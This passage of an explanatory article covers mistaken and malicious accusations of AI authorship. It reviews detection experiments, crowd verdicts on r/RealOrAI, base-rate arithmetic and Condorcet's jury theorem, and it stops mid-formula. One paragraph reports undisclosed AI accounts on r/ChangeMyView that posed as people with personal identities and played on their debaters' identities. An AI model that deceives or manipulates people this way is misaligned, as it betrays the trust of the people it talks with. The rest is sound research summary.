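# Mistaken and malicious accusations of AI use when crowds police suspected machine-made content

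## What counts as accusing someone of using AI, and how can it go wrong?

An accusation of AI use is a claim, public or private, that a generative AI system produced all or part of a work that a person presents as their own. These systems produce text, images, music or video on request. They reached the general public with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in late 2022, and their output now appears in forums, bookshops and art markets, often without a label. Many people now look for signs of AI use and speak up when they think they have found some.

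Accusations of this kind are now routine. In *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) counted 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors placed on pages between October 2024 and September 2026 to mark text they believed an AI had written. On X, contributors to the Community Notes programme attach corrections to other people's posts. About 11% of the notes in the dataset behind *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) refer to AI, compared with fewer than 1% of the posts. The word "crowd" can be misleading, though, because three of the 797 Wikipedia editors placed about 70% of the tags that Morgenstern and colleagues could trace to an editor.

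### Why communities police

Undisclosed machine-made work is common. Coral Hart, who says she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025 under 21 pen names, advises other authors not to disclose their use of AI, according to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), an article on the news blog of a company that sells AI writing software. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (Dibia, 2026) cites a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon. Books that detection software identified as having substantial AI text were taking top sales positions from books without any, and none of the identified books disclosed it. Detection software makes mistakes, so the exact share is uncertain, but readers are right to suspect that some books on sale are machine-made.

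Buyers also have a grievance that does not depend on the quality of the work. In *But Can You Draw It Live?*, Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 members of a Chinese community in which people commission anime-style pictures from artists. Customers there pay for an artist's labour and care as much as for the finished image, so if software drew the picture, they have not received what they paid for. Some also fear that an artist will feed the buyer's private character designs into an AI model without asking.

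Attention and candour are at stake in a discussion forum. Unidentified outside researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum whose members invite others to argue them out of an opinion, and stopped after a backlash over the ethics. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the archive of comments that the moderators later released. In over two thirds of them, the AI adopted a personal identity or played on the identity of the person it was debating. IFWG Publishing's *A Public Announcement Concerning Generative AI* (2026) describes a more mundane problem for publishers, a growing number of AI-written submissions that take editors time to reject.

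Platforms do only part of the policing of AI-generated content themselves. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) collected the published rules of 40 popular social media platforms in spring 2025 and found that 13 had no explicit rules on such content. Members who want a human space therefore have good reason to keep watch. But their watchfulness has a drawback. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes from earlier experiments that merely suspecting AI involvement lowers trust between people.

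### Where an accusation goes

The simplest way to accuse someone is to comment under the work. A comment starts no formal procedure, but others can pile on. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* describes a Reddit user named Campbell who defended herself against such comments roughly a dozen times in five months, some of which became harassment. A Wikipedia tag is more formal. It puts a warning banner on the page and adds the page to a list for other editors to check.

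A report, or flag, is a complaint sent through a platform's tool, and the accused person may never see it. TikTok tells users to report undisclosed AI content under a heading that also covers harmful deepfakes. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers that bans AI-written answers, tells users to report them as plagiarism. In *The Uncanny Valley and the Rising Power of Anti-AI Sentiment*, a Hacker News thread that jcbritton opened in April 2026, one commenter described downvoting any post with em dashes and reporting it as spam. This is a single anecdote, but it shows how an accusation of AI use can reach a moderator labeled as something else.

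The response to a report depends on the platform. Moderators may remove the content, make it less visible or suspend the account. Platforms may also attach an AI label, usually through automatic detection. Gao and colleagues found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that described an appeal for human-made work labelled by mistake.

People can also accuse someone by voting. A downvote pushes a post out of sight without any explanation. In the community that Shen and colleagues studied, an accuser can challenge an artist to draw a new picture on a livestream, and the spectators then vote on whether the artist used AI in the disputed picture. Both sides often stake money on the vote beforehand, sometimes two or three times the price of the commission.

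Accusations in shop reviews act more slowly, and their effect is harder to trace. Dibia examined 863 low-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestselling books and found that about 4% alleged AI authorship. Books with such reviews ranked no lower than the others. However, all the books came from bestseller lists, so the sample could not include books whose sales had already collapsed because of suspicion.

An accusation probably has the most serious consequences when it is made to a publisher, agent or client, because that person can end a contract without a public process. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts the case of Jerry Falade, whose debut crime novel drew a reported offer of more than two million dollars. People who had read the manuscript began to say it looked like AI, and within days Falade's own agents withdrew the book because they could no longer establish how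 it had been written. Falade denies using AI and says nobody asked him anything.

### Four kinds of accusation

Some accusations are correct. When the publisher Tor released the cover of *This Crown Will Not Rule Me*, readers told the novelists who write as Ilona Andrews that parts of it looked machine-made. In *Generative AI on This Crown's Cover*, Andrews (2026) describes asking Tor for proof that a person had made the art. Tor then confirmed that the image contained AI-generated material and withdrew it, according to Entangled Text's *Tor pulls Ilona Andrews cover after finding generative AI* (2026).

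Other accusations are honest mistakes, in which the accuser believes the claim but is wrong. The comic artist David Revoy has gathered dozens of comments that call his drawings AI-generated or wonder whether they are. Most of these commenters presumably mean what they write, but Revoy (2026) says in *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* that he makes every piece by hand, and that the comments continue even though he shares time-lapse recordings of the work.

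In other cases "AI" is an insult or a complaint about quality, and the speaker may have no real theory of who made the work. Dibia found two reviewers who complained of AI text in books from 2018 and 2019, which could not have contained it because ChatGPT did not yet exist. The reviewers were objecting to prose they found generic. Morgenstern and colleagues showed students in Vermont a short conversation in which one person tells another "this feels very chatgpt", and some of the students took the remark as a rebuke of the other person's attitude. The phrase "AI slop" is used similarly. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analyzed 25 million comments from Hacker News and Reddit and found that the share of accusations using a pejorative label rose more than tenfold between 2023 and 2026.

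Finally, some accusations are meant to harm. The accuser might be a rival who wants the commission, or someone with a grudge who knows the work is genuine or doesn't care whether it is. The accuser can act alone or recruit others to send reports together, known as mass reporting. An accusation's truth has to be judged separately from its motive, because a jealous competitor may expose real AI use and a well-meaning fan may ruin an innocent artist.

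An outsider usually has little evidence of the accuser's motive or of who made the work. The comment "this is AI" reads the same whether it comes from a careful observer or an enemy. Accusers often don't explain their reasons, and only about half of the Wikipedia tags came with one. Authorship is hardly easier to check, because most creative work happens in private.

In November 2026, fans of the role-playing game Pathfinder on Reddit flagged seven illustrations in a new book, *Feybound*, as suspected AI art. The publisher, Paizo, replied that the artist denied using AI, its art director supported the artist, and its contracts exclude AI (Entangled Text, *Paizo denies AI art in Feybound after fans flag seven*, 2026). Tor's contracts also excluded AI, so the clause is weak evidence that the artist didn't use it. The denial may well be true, but nobody outside the company can confirm it.

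Even an investigation with access to the files can be inconclusive. The Canadian publisher Boréal dropped the novelist Thélyson Orélien after an outside analysis found AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files. But it also said that it could not establish exactly how he had used AI and that there may never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author over* (2026). Orélien denies using AI for the novel but admits to "mistakes" of plagiarism, according to Rivet's *Top-selling novelist denies AI use, admits plagiarism 'mistakes'* (2026). Disputes like these lack ground truth, an independently established answer against which to check a judgement.

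### Counting the errors

When researchers know which texts were written by AI, they can measure how well a group of judges identifies them. Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a forum's members look at 100 posts, 10 written by AI and 90 by people.

| | Judged machine-made | Judged human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really machine-made | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Really human | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

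The 9 human posts that members mistook for machine-made are false positives, and each one is a potential wrongful accusation. The 2 machine-made posts that they missed are false negatives. Recall is the share of machine-made posts that members caught, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of human posts that they mistook for machine-made, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of their "AI" verdicts that were correct, here 8 out of 17, or about 47%.

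These members catch most of the machine-made posts and clear nine in ten human writers, yet more than half of the people they accuse are innocent. Their overall accuracy hides this problem, because they are right about 89 posts out of 100. A forum that never accused anyone would be right about 90.

The reason is the base rate, the share of all posts that are machine-made, which is 10% in the example. If software had written 50 of the 100 posts, members with the same skill would have caught 40 of them and wrongly accused 5 people, for a precision of 89%. At a base rate of 1%, for every thousand posts they would catch 8 machine-made ones and wrongly accuse 99 human writers, so about one accusation in thirteen would be right. Real judges tend to be less accurate than those in the example. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) cites a large online guessing game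 in which players did only modestly better than chance.

The share of text that is AI-generated varies widely between venues. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that the detector GPTZero rated fewer than 1% of 3,000 comments from political forums on Reddit as probably AI-generated, compared with up to 20% of United Nations press releases from the same year. Those numbers are old and include the detector's errors. Still, a habit of suspicion that serves an editor well in one venue could produce mostly false accusations in another where AI text is rarer.

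A reviewer who writes "AI" as an insult, meaning "dull", is not trying to identify machine-made work. A researcher who counts the remark as a real accusation will underestimate how well the crowd recognises such work.

### What counts as "AI use"

The table also treats every post as either machine-made or human, but much work is a mix of the two. A writer may have software correct the spelling, translate a draft, suggest an outline or rewrite a paragraph, and people disagree about which of these count as using AI. Translation already complicates the measurements, since the same researchers thought the rise in flagged United Nations press releases might come from texts translated into English.

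Platforms differ on what counts as AI use. Gao and colleagues found that only nine of the 40 explicitly define AI-generated content or a related term. TikTok's definition covers any image, video or audio that AI has generated or modified. Pixiv, a Japanese site for illustrators, counts only work in which AI does all or most of the production. Medium, a site for essays, exempts grammar and spelling checkers and help with outlines from its disclosure rule, while Yelp forbids using AI even to revise a review. A drawing with an AI-retouched background is AI-generated by TikTok's definition but not by Pixiv's, so the same accusation could be correct on one site and mistaken on the other.

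Smaller communities also disagree about which uses of AI are acceptable. The artists and buyers Shen and colleagues interviewed broadly opposed AI but disagreed about using it for inspiration, tracing or pose references. The Society of Authors, a British writers' organisation, withdrew from its own Ethical AI Charter a week after the launch because of a backlash from members, according to The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*.

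In some disputes, therefore, people agree on the facts but disagree about the rule. *Art Spiegelman used AI for the new edition of 9/11 book* (Chiu-Tabet, 2026) reports that the cartoonist disclosed using AI to make a sticker for the cover of a new edition of his book on the September 11 attacks, so the only question was whether he should have done it. Philippe Jaenada won the Prix Goncourt, France's best-known literary award, in November 2026 and said on the radio the next day that he had used ChatGPT three times while writing the novel. Two months earlier, the same jury had struck Orélien's book from its longlist over suspected AI use, as *Prix Goncourt winner Philippe Jaenada admits he used* (Entangled Text, 2026) notes. Better detection might show what Orélien did, but the jury would still have to decide how much help from software a prizewinning novelist may accept.

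## How well can individual people recognise machine-made content?

Researchers test how well people recognise machine-made content by showing them works of known origin and asking whether a person or a machine made them. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found average accuracies ranging from 28%, for university instructors looking for machine translations, to 100%, for two poetry critics. Researchers in 17 of the studies doubted that people beat chance, while those in six concluded that people could.

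Ramos concludes that people are unreliable judges, and most of the studies support this. But the review makes them look somewhat worse than they are, because Ramos calculated each study's margin of error from the number of judges and ignored how many works each judge saw. Two people who rated application essays for a physical therapy programme were 97% and 99% accurate, yet by this method even their scores could be luck.

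### The main experiments

Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, asked 214 people to judge 500 texts in ten genres. People had written half of the texts, and language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, had written the rest. Across 7,943 usable judgements, the participants were right about 59% of the time, while two automated detectors reached 88% on the same material. The participants leaned slightly towards answering "human". That would protect innocent writers if it held outside the laboratory, but a forum member who is already suspicious may lean the other way.

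*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports results from JudgeGPT, a website where visitors rate news fragments on a sliding scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Across 2,318 ratings from 1,054 people, the average ratings of machine-written and human-written fragments did not differ significantly. Loth and colleagues conclude that humans cannot tell the difference, but the experiment included too little human writing to support so strong a claim. About 98% of the fragments were machine-made, so if the ratings followed the same split, fewer than 50 of them concerned human writing. The counts are also inconsistent, because Loth and colleagues state that each participant rated at least five fragments, which would come to more than 5,000 ratings.

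Anyone can take the three online quizzes in Lancaster University's *Original editions*, which had 9,630 completed attempts by 20 July 2026. Participants correctly identified 64.8% of hotel reviews, 69.8% of short speech clips and 54.6% of singing samples. They chose to take part, and some may have played more than once, so the scores do not describe the general public. The scores also do not prove that speech is easier to judge than music. According to Lancaster University's *Speech editions*, the speech clips last three to five seconds and come from a 2019 research collection, so the synthetic voices are now seven years old.

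*Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025), which the computational linguistics conference ACL published in July 2026, reports a far higher figure, an average accuracy of 87.6%. Its 19 annotators judged almost 9,000 examples from 16 datasets in nine languages, including news, student essays, peer reviews and tweets. Wang and colleagues chose only native speakers who researched or worked with language models, because they wanted to find the upper limit of human ability. For most of the datasets they relied on a single annotator.

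The highest scores come from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They paid freelancers to read nonfiction articles of under 1,000 words, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by AI under the same headlines. On the first 60 articles, four people who never used AI, or never used it for writing, caught 56.7% of the AI articles but mistook about 52% of the human ones for AI. Five people who often used it for writing and editing caught 92.7% of the AI articles and mistook 3.3% of the human ones for AI.

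These five, whom the researchers call experts, then judged 240 more articles. Some came from newer models, and the researchers had disguised some by paraphrasing them or by telling the AI which habits to avoid. The experts' majority vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles. Individually, they were less reliable. The table gives each expert's recall and false-positive rate over all the articles and over the hardest batch, in which the AI articles were disguised work by OpenAI's o1-Pro.

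| Expert | Recall, all articles | False-positive rate, all articles | Recall, hardest batch | False-positive rate, hardest batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 6.7% | 90.0% | 23.3% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 12.0% | 86.7% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 2.0% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 6.0% | 100% | 0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 1.3% | 93.3% | 0% |

Expert 3 missed every AI article in the hardest batch, and Expert 1 mistook 7 of that batch's 30 human articles for AI writing. The near-perfect score therefore applies only to the group as a whole. It is also unclear how common such skill is. Russell and colleagues noticed one freelancer's excellent results and then recruited four others with similar backgrounds. All four did well, so the first result was probably not a fluke, but five people are too few to show how well frequent users in general can do.

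### Why the scores differ

The right kind of experience explains part of the spread. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested 254 Czech speakers and found no link between how often they used language models and how well they recognised AI text. This does not necessarily contradict Russell and colleagues, whose experts were heavy users, because the Czech survey asked only how often people used the models. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every day gets less practice than an editor who spends the day correcting its drafts. Russell's weaker group also included people who used AI for other purposes.

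People who are more suspicious of machine-written text are not necessarily better at recognising it. *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an analysis of JudgeGPT data from 504 people, found that participants who were more familiar with fake news were more suspicious that a text was machine-written but hardly any more accurate. The team's earlier paper had reported a moderate link between familiarity and accuracy, so whether familiarity helps remains unsettled.

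Accuracy also depends on the task. Most of Wang and colleagues' annotators saw two texts side by side and knew that exactly one was human, so they only had to decide which seemed more human. Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, gives a rough estimate of how much this helps. It assumes that each text gives the reader a noisy impression of how machine-like it is. Let *d* be the gap between the average impressions of AI and human texts, in standard deviations. With equal numbers of both, an unbiased reader is right about a single text with probability Φ(*d*/2) and about a pair with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An accuracy of 87.6% on pairs implies a *d* of about 1.63, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 79% on single texts.

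Showing texts in pairs therefore explains only a small part of the gap between 87.6% and the 59% in *TURING*. One of Wang and colleagues' own tests fits this estimate, as three annotators scored 97% on Chinese student essays even though both texts in a pair could be human or both could be AI. Still, someone reading a forum has no matching text to compare and cannot assume that any of the text is AI-written.

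Attention and effort seem to help. In *Interrupting the Chain*, judgements made within 34 seconds, the quicker half, were right about a text's origin 47.8% of the time, compared with 56.4% for the slower half. The slower readers may have been more interested, so this does not show that hurrying causes mistakes. A warning may matter more. Ramos describes a small study in which women chatted with a partner who was sometimes an AI. Those who knew this beforehand identified the partner correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not.

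A reader who can ask questions has more evidence. Lancaster University's *Turing text editions* describes a pilot in which people exchanged three questions each way with a partner on an imitation dating app. Of the 18 people who had an AI partner, 17 recognised it. But the matching conversations between two humans were incomplete in the July 2026 results, so it is still unknown how many humans the same questioners would have mistaken for a machine.

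Genre makes an equally large difference. In the study by Wang and colleagues, annotators were right about all of one set of Arabic news articles but only 50.1% of Arabic tweets, which are short and were shown one at a time. They scored 50.7% on Vietnamese Wikipedia text, even though they saw it in pairs. The researchers attribute this to language models training on so much of Wikipedia that they imitate it well. Kalashnikova and colleagues, by contrast, found factual and structured formats easier to judge than complex ones, so no simple ranking of genres holds across the experiments.

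Finally, accuracy depends on which system made the work and what its user asked for. In one image study that Ramos reviewed, people identified 63.7% of AI-generated pictures overall but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev. Work from a more powerful system can be easier to recognise. Wang's Italian annotator scored 100% against GPT-4o but 88% against a small model adapted to Italian. Prompts had a stronger effect. When the annotators wrote new instructions telling the models to avoid the signs they had noticed, their average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%.

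### Results from models that have been replaced

Newer language models have since replaced all those named in these experiments. *Can Humans Tell?* used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and three small open models. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o and its contemporaries, Milička and colleagues used GPT-4o alone, and Russell and colleagues used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-Pro. Researchers still cite some older results. Dibia mentions a finding that training raised people's accuracy to only about 55%, but that study used GPT-3, which predates ChatGPT.

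It is unclear whether the scores have risen or fallen. Newer models have probably lost some of the habits that made older ones recognisable, and Expert 3's failure shows how suddenly a method can stop working. But readers have also had more time to become familiar with AI prose.

Software has become better at recognising AI-written text. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested language models as detectors on a sample of 860 documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time about whether a human or an AI had written the prose, and Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. AI-written text evidently differs from human writing in ways that most readers miss.

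### Which cues work

A cue is diagnostic if it appears much more often in machine-made work than in comparable human work. Many cues that people find convincing don't meet this test. Even a diagnostic cue will often lead people to suspect human writers where AI text is rare.

The inexperienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study relied on weak cues. They took any rare or fancy word as a sign of AI, and they attributed neutral prose to a machine, which caused many false accusations. They also expected people to make fewer errors than AI, but the professional human writers made more small ones. Participants in Milička and colleagues' study who shared this last belief did worse.

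Readability misled the Czech participants even more. They tended to assume that the more readable passage was the human one, but they found the human passage easier to read in only about 30% of pairs. They also expected AI to sound formal, static and carefully prepared, which helped them when the AI passage fit that description but misled them when the human passage did.

Warmth and detail are also unreliable signs of a human author. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that readers of diabetes advice treated emotion as evidence of a person, although the AI-generated advice contained it too. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) summarises earlier research finding that personal anecdotes and concrete facts can mislead readers in the same way. Spelling mistakes are easy to fake. Lancaster University's *Text editions* explains that the researchers told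 the AI to include typing errors in some of the hotel reviews in its quiz.

Different readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same quality. Participants in *TURING* associated a lack of cohesion with AI, while the Czech participants without feedback associated AI with high cohesion. The Vermont students surveyed by Morgenstern and colleagues cited a neutral, emotionless tone as a sign of AI, while Wikipedia editors cited enthusiasm. Each cue may be useful in its own setting, since an encyclopedia article should not sound enthusiastic, but neither works everywhere.

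The experts in Russell's study used more specific knowledge. Their explanations mentioned vocabulary most often, in 53% of cases, followed by sentence structure in 36%. They looked for words that AI overuses, such as "testament" and "crucial", for sentences built on "not only ... but also", and for examples that always came in threes. They also noticed when every person quoted in an article sounded like the author. One expert noticed the invented names. At least 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and by Claude 3.5 Sonnet featured an Emily or a Sarah.

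These cues worked for those models and those articles, but they go out of date quickly. o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people. It also used contractions and slang, which Expert 3 regarded as human. Even vocabulary, the best-known cue, led to mistakes. About 31% of the experts' explanations for false accusations cited it, typically when a journalist had used a word such as "delve". As AI phrases become familiar, people may pick them up or avoid them, which would change how useful those phrases are for identifying AI text.

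Wang and colleagues list broader differences that recurred across languages. Human texts contained more names, dates and places, showed more knowledge of local culture and varied more in length and mood. AI texts had tidier formatting and occasionally slipped into another language. Better prompts supplied much of the missing detail, but cultural knowledge and variety were harder to add, so those may be the more durable signs. Formatting is a weaker cue than it appears, because the researchers suspect that some human texts were plain blocks only because of how earlier projects had collected and converted them. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) raises the more general concern that some supposed marks of AI writing come from the prompts or datasets researchers happened to use.

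### Can people learn?

The Czech experiment tested whether practice with feedback improves both accuracy and confidence. Each participant read 17 pairs of passages, each passage about 100 words long. Both passages in a pair continued the same human-written text, one written by the original author and the other by GPT-4o. Participants picked the passage they thought was human-written and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of them, chosen at random, learned the right answer after each pair, and the others saw their results only at the end.

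People who received feedback were right 65.1% of the time and improved over the session, while those without it were right 55.4% of the time and did not improve. People were assigned to the groups at random, so feedback probably caused the difference. It apparently helped by discouraging bad rules. A few people without feedback were repeatedly wrong, probably because they kept applying a false rule, and nobody in the other group showed this pattern.

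Feedback's effect on confidence matters more for accusations. Both groups' confidence averaged a little above 4 out of 7. But among people without feedback, greater confidence went with lower accuracy, and answers given with the highest confidence were right less often than chance. With feedback this pattern disappeared, and the most confident answers were usually right. Russell's inexperienced readers were also overconfident. They performed at about chance, yet their confidence averaged 4.03 out of 5, compared with 4.39 for the experts. An accuser's certainty is therefore almost no evidence that content is machine-made, unless the accuser has had a chance to learn from mistakes.

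Training can also help with images. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute course raised analysts' accuracy by nine percentage points from a baseline of 72%. Their false-positive rate fell by about 14 points, though with a wide margin of error, so they had not just learned to call more pictures fake. But *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) describes the gains in earlier research on artificial faces as modest and unstable, and in *TURING*, accuracy barely rose as participants judged more texts.

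The Czech participants practised on one model during one session, and most were young and university-educated. It is unclear whether their skill would last for months or carry over to a model with a different style. Expert 3's experience suggests that people need fresh examples whenever the models change.

### The annotator and the commenter

Russell's experts earned $2 per article for reading the whole text, marking the passages that influenced them and writing a paragraph of explanation. Russell and colleagues consider such review impractical for moderating online forums because there is too much to read.

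A passing commenter usually has less to go on. The post may be only a few lines long, with no text to compare it to, and the commenter may have glanced at it for seconds and is not asked to give reasons. Most importantly, outside dedicated communities such as Reddit's r/RealOrAI, commenters seldom find out whether they were right. In this they are like the Czech group that received no feedback, whose most confident answers were the least accurate.

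If both of Russell's groups judged 1,000 posts, 100 of them AI-written, as accurately as they judged the first 60 articles, the experts would catch about 93 of the AI posts and wrongly accuse about 30 human writers. Roughly three in four of their accusations would be correct. The inexperienced readers would catch about 57 and wrongly accuse about 470, so only one in nine of their accusations would be correct, hardly better than picking posts at random.

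## Does pooling many people's judgements give a reliable verdict?

One commenter's suspicion is weak evidence, but a public accusation usually attracts other commenters. If they make different mistakes, the majority can be right more often than individual commenters are. Pooling helped the five experts in Russell and colleagues' study, whose majority vote misjudged only one of 300 articles. But those experts were unusually skilled and gave separate verdicts, whereas forum members vary in skill and can read each other's comments before writing their own.

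### The r/RealOrAI study

The most direct evidence about forums comes from r/RealOrAI, a Reddit community where members debate whether photos, videos and other media are real or AI-generated. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, collected 7,945 posts and 288,277 comments from it, from August 2022 to April 2026. The analysis starts on 13 May 2025, when a moderation bot began operating, and about 92% of the posts came after that date.

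Some members post an item because they don't know where it came from and want help. Others know the answer but post to test the community, and mark their posts as "guess". Nobody may reveal the answer to a guess post in the comments, and anyone who calls an item AI-generated must explain why. After twelve hours, the bot publishes a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the comments lean towards AI. It also privately messages the submitter to ask for the answer, which it then publishes. Commenters in the first twelve hours can therefore see each other's comments, but not the score or the answer.

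Of the 898 guess posts, 285 had both a score and an answer. Elmas used a score of 0.5 to separate "real" verdicts from "AI" verdicts.

| | Community verdict: AI | Community verdict: real | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really AI-generated | 95 | 24 | 119 |
| Really real | 55 | 111 | 166 |
| Total | 150 | 135 | 285 |

The community was right about 72.3% of the posts. Calling every post real would have been correct for about 58% of them, so the discussion produced some information. But the community called 55 real posts AI, more than twice the 24 AI posts it missed. It caught 80% of the AI posts (recall) and wrongly flagged 33% of the real ones (the false-positive rate). Its precision was 63%, so more than a third of the posts it called AI were real.

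Most of the errors involved photos. Members called 34 of 105 real photos AI and missed 16 of 74 AI-generated ones. They missed only 3 of 21 AI-generated videos but called 8 of 23 real videos AI, so they were no better at recognising real videos than real photos.

These figures depend on submitters answering truthfully, because the bot cannot check their answers. Only about 37% of guess posts received an answer, and Elmas suspects that submitters who reply are more confident about their own material. Elmas also suggests that discussion helps, comparing the 72% with the 62% that players scored in the large online guessing game mentioned earlier. That comparison is weak because the game used different images and its players guessed alone.

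Members became more suspicious during the year. The odds that they would call a real post AI rose by about 16% a month, which would compound to roughly a fivefold increase over eleven months. They also seemed to get better at catching AI posts at a similar rate, though that trend fell just short of statistical significance. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the paper's test found no significant change in overall accuracy, although its introduction describes a decline.

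This pattern suggests that members became more likely to answer "AI" regardless of what they saw, without getting better at telling what was AI-generated and what wasn't. Wrongful accusations then increase even though overall accuracy stays the same. Elmas cannot say why this happened. AI-generated media may have become more realistic, the community's norms may have shifted, or submitters may have started choosing different material.

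### Reasons and sources

Elmas also collected comments that gave an explicit reason, by searching for a verdict followed by a word such as "because" or "since". Language models then discarded comments that were not about the item and labelled the rest by verdict and type of reason. On guess posts with a known answer, 594 of these comments gave a clear verdict, and 66% of them were right. Elmas then took the majority verdict of these comments on each post.

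| Reasoned comments on the post | Posts | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, both agreeing | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

Elmas concludes that pooling helps once enough people give reasons. The last two rows, with 9 correct verdicts out of 20 and 23 out of 27, are too small to establish a threshold at four. Posts that attract four arguments may also be easier to judge, perhaps because they contain something definite to point at. A shared leaning can also spoil a vote. In the row for three comments, 9 of the 11 errors were real posts called AI, because two suspicious people are enough to outvote a third.

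Across the whole forum, about 70% of the 10,745 comments that gave reasons mentioned how the item looked or sounded, such as a distorted hand or a strange background. Commenters traced the item to a source in only 3.9% of them, for example with a reverse image search. Those commenters concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all comments that gave reasons, so tracing mostly served to clear real material. Unlike inspecting details such as hands, tracing can settle a case. If someone finds the same photograph in a newspaper from 2012, today's image generators cannot have made it.

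In February 2026 the bot began adding a short summary of each thread's arguments, and about 21% of 821 summaries mentioned a traced source. Elmas takes the rise from 3.9% as a sign that discussion works as a filter, in which one good find outweighs many vague impressions. Part of the rise occurs because a summary covers a whole thread and so has more chances to include a rare argument than a single comment does. Elmas also could not test whether threads with a traced source reached better verdicts, because 774 of the summaries came from help posts, which have no confirmed answer.

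Tracing is probably more common elsewhere, because a link to the source of a guess post would give the answer away. Elmas also warns that a mistaken claim about a source could sway the people in a thread as easily as a correct one.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical case for trusting a crowd goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published his jury theorem in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe such theorems as the technical core of the argument that democracies tend to make good decisions. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original assumptions. The judges choose between exactly two answers, one of them correct. Each judge has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the judges do not influence each other or share any outside influence. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises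 toward 100% as the group grows.

If five independent judges are each right 66% of the time, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. This is the sum of the chances that all five are right (12.5%), exactly four are right (32.3%) and exactly three are right (33.2%). With 25 such judges, the majority is right about 95% of the time, and with 101, more than 99.9% of the time.

Posts on r/RealOrAI received about 36 comments on average, and the comments that gave reasons were 66% accurate. The community's verdict was right only 72% of the time. A majority vote of three independent judges, each 66% accurate, would be right about 73% of the time, and five would do better. The comparison is rough, because many comments are replies or jokes and the 66% covers only commenters who gave reasons. Still, 72% is so far below what 36 such judges would achieve that the commenters were very unlikely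 to be independent in Condorcet's sense.

A majority's reliability also depends on the size of its lead. If AI and real items are equally common and the theorem's other assumptions hold, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*d*). The total number of votes does not appear in the formula, so a vote of eight to six is as convincing as a vote of two to nil. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the example of 14 judges who are each 70% accurate. Their majority is right 94% of the time on average, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote splits eight to six. A narrow lead in a thread with dozens of votes is therefore weaker evidence than the number of votes suggests.

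### When the judges share a mistake

An average accuracy of 66% can hide large differences between items. Suppose 80 out of 100 pictures are straightforward, and each judge is right about them 75% of the time. The other 20 are misleading, perhaps real photographs with odd lighting, and each judge is right about those only 30% of the time. The average accuracy across all 100 pictures is then 66%.

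More votes improve the verdict on straightforward pictures but worsen it on misleading ones, because the theorem works in reverse when *p* is below one half. A single judge is right about a misleading picture 30% of the time, a majority of five 16% of the time and a majority of 25 less than 2% of the time. As the crowd grows, its overall accuracy approaches a limit of 80%. It is then wrong about nearly all of the misleading pictures, with about 70% of its members agreeing on the wrong answer, so asking more people would not help the owner of such a photograph.

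Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) reach a similar but more general conclusion. They argue that voters are almost never independent, and they replace the claim that large crowds are infallible with a theorem that large crowds are "fallible but better than small groups". The example fits this theorem, with accuracy rising from 66% for one judge to 75% for five and about 80% for 25. But the improvement depends on misleading items being in the minority. People choose guess posts as puzzles, so r/RealOrAI may contain an unusually large share of misleading items.

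A correlation, *r*, measures how far judges make the same mistakes. It is 0 if one judge's error on an item says nothing about whether another judge will also be wrong, and 1 if they always go wrong together. The share of *n* independent judges who get an item right has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. If every pair of judges has correlation *r*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The crowd then varies as much as a smaller crowd of independent judges, whose size is the effective number of votes:

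*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

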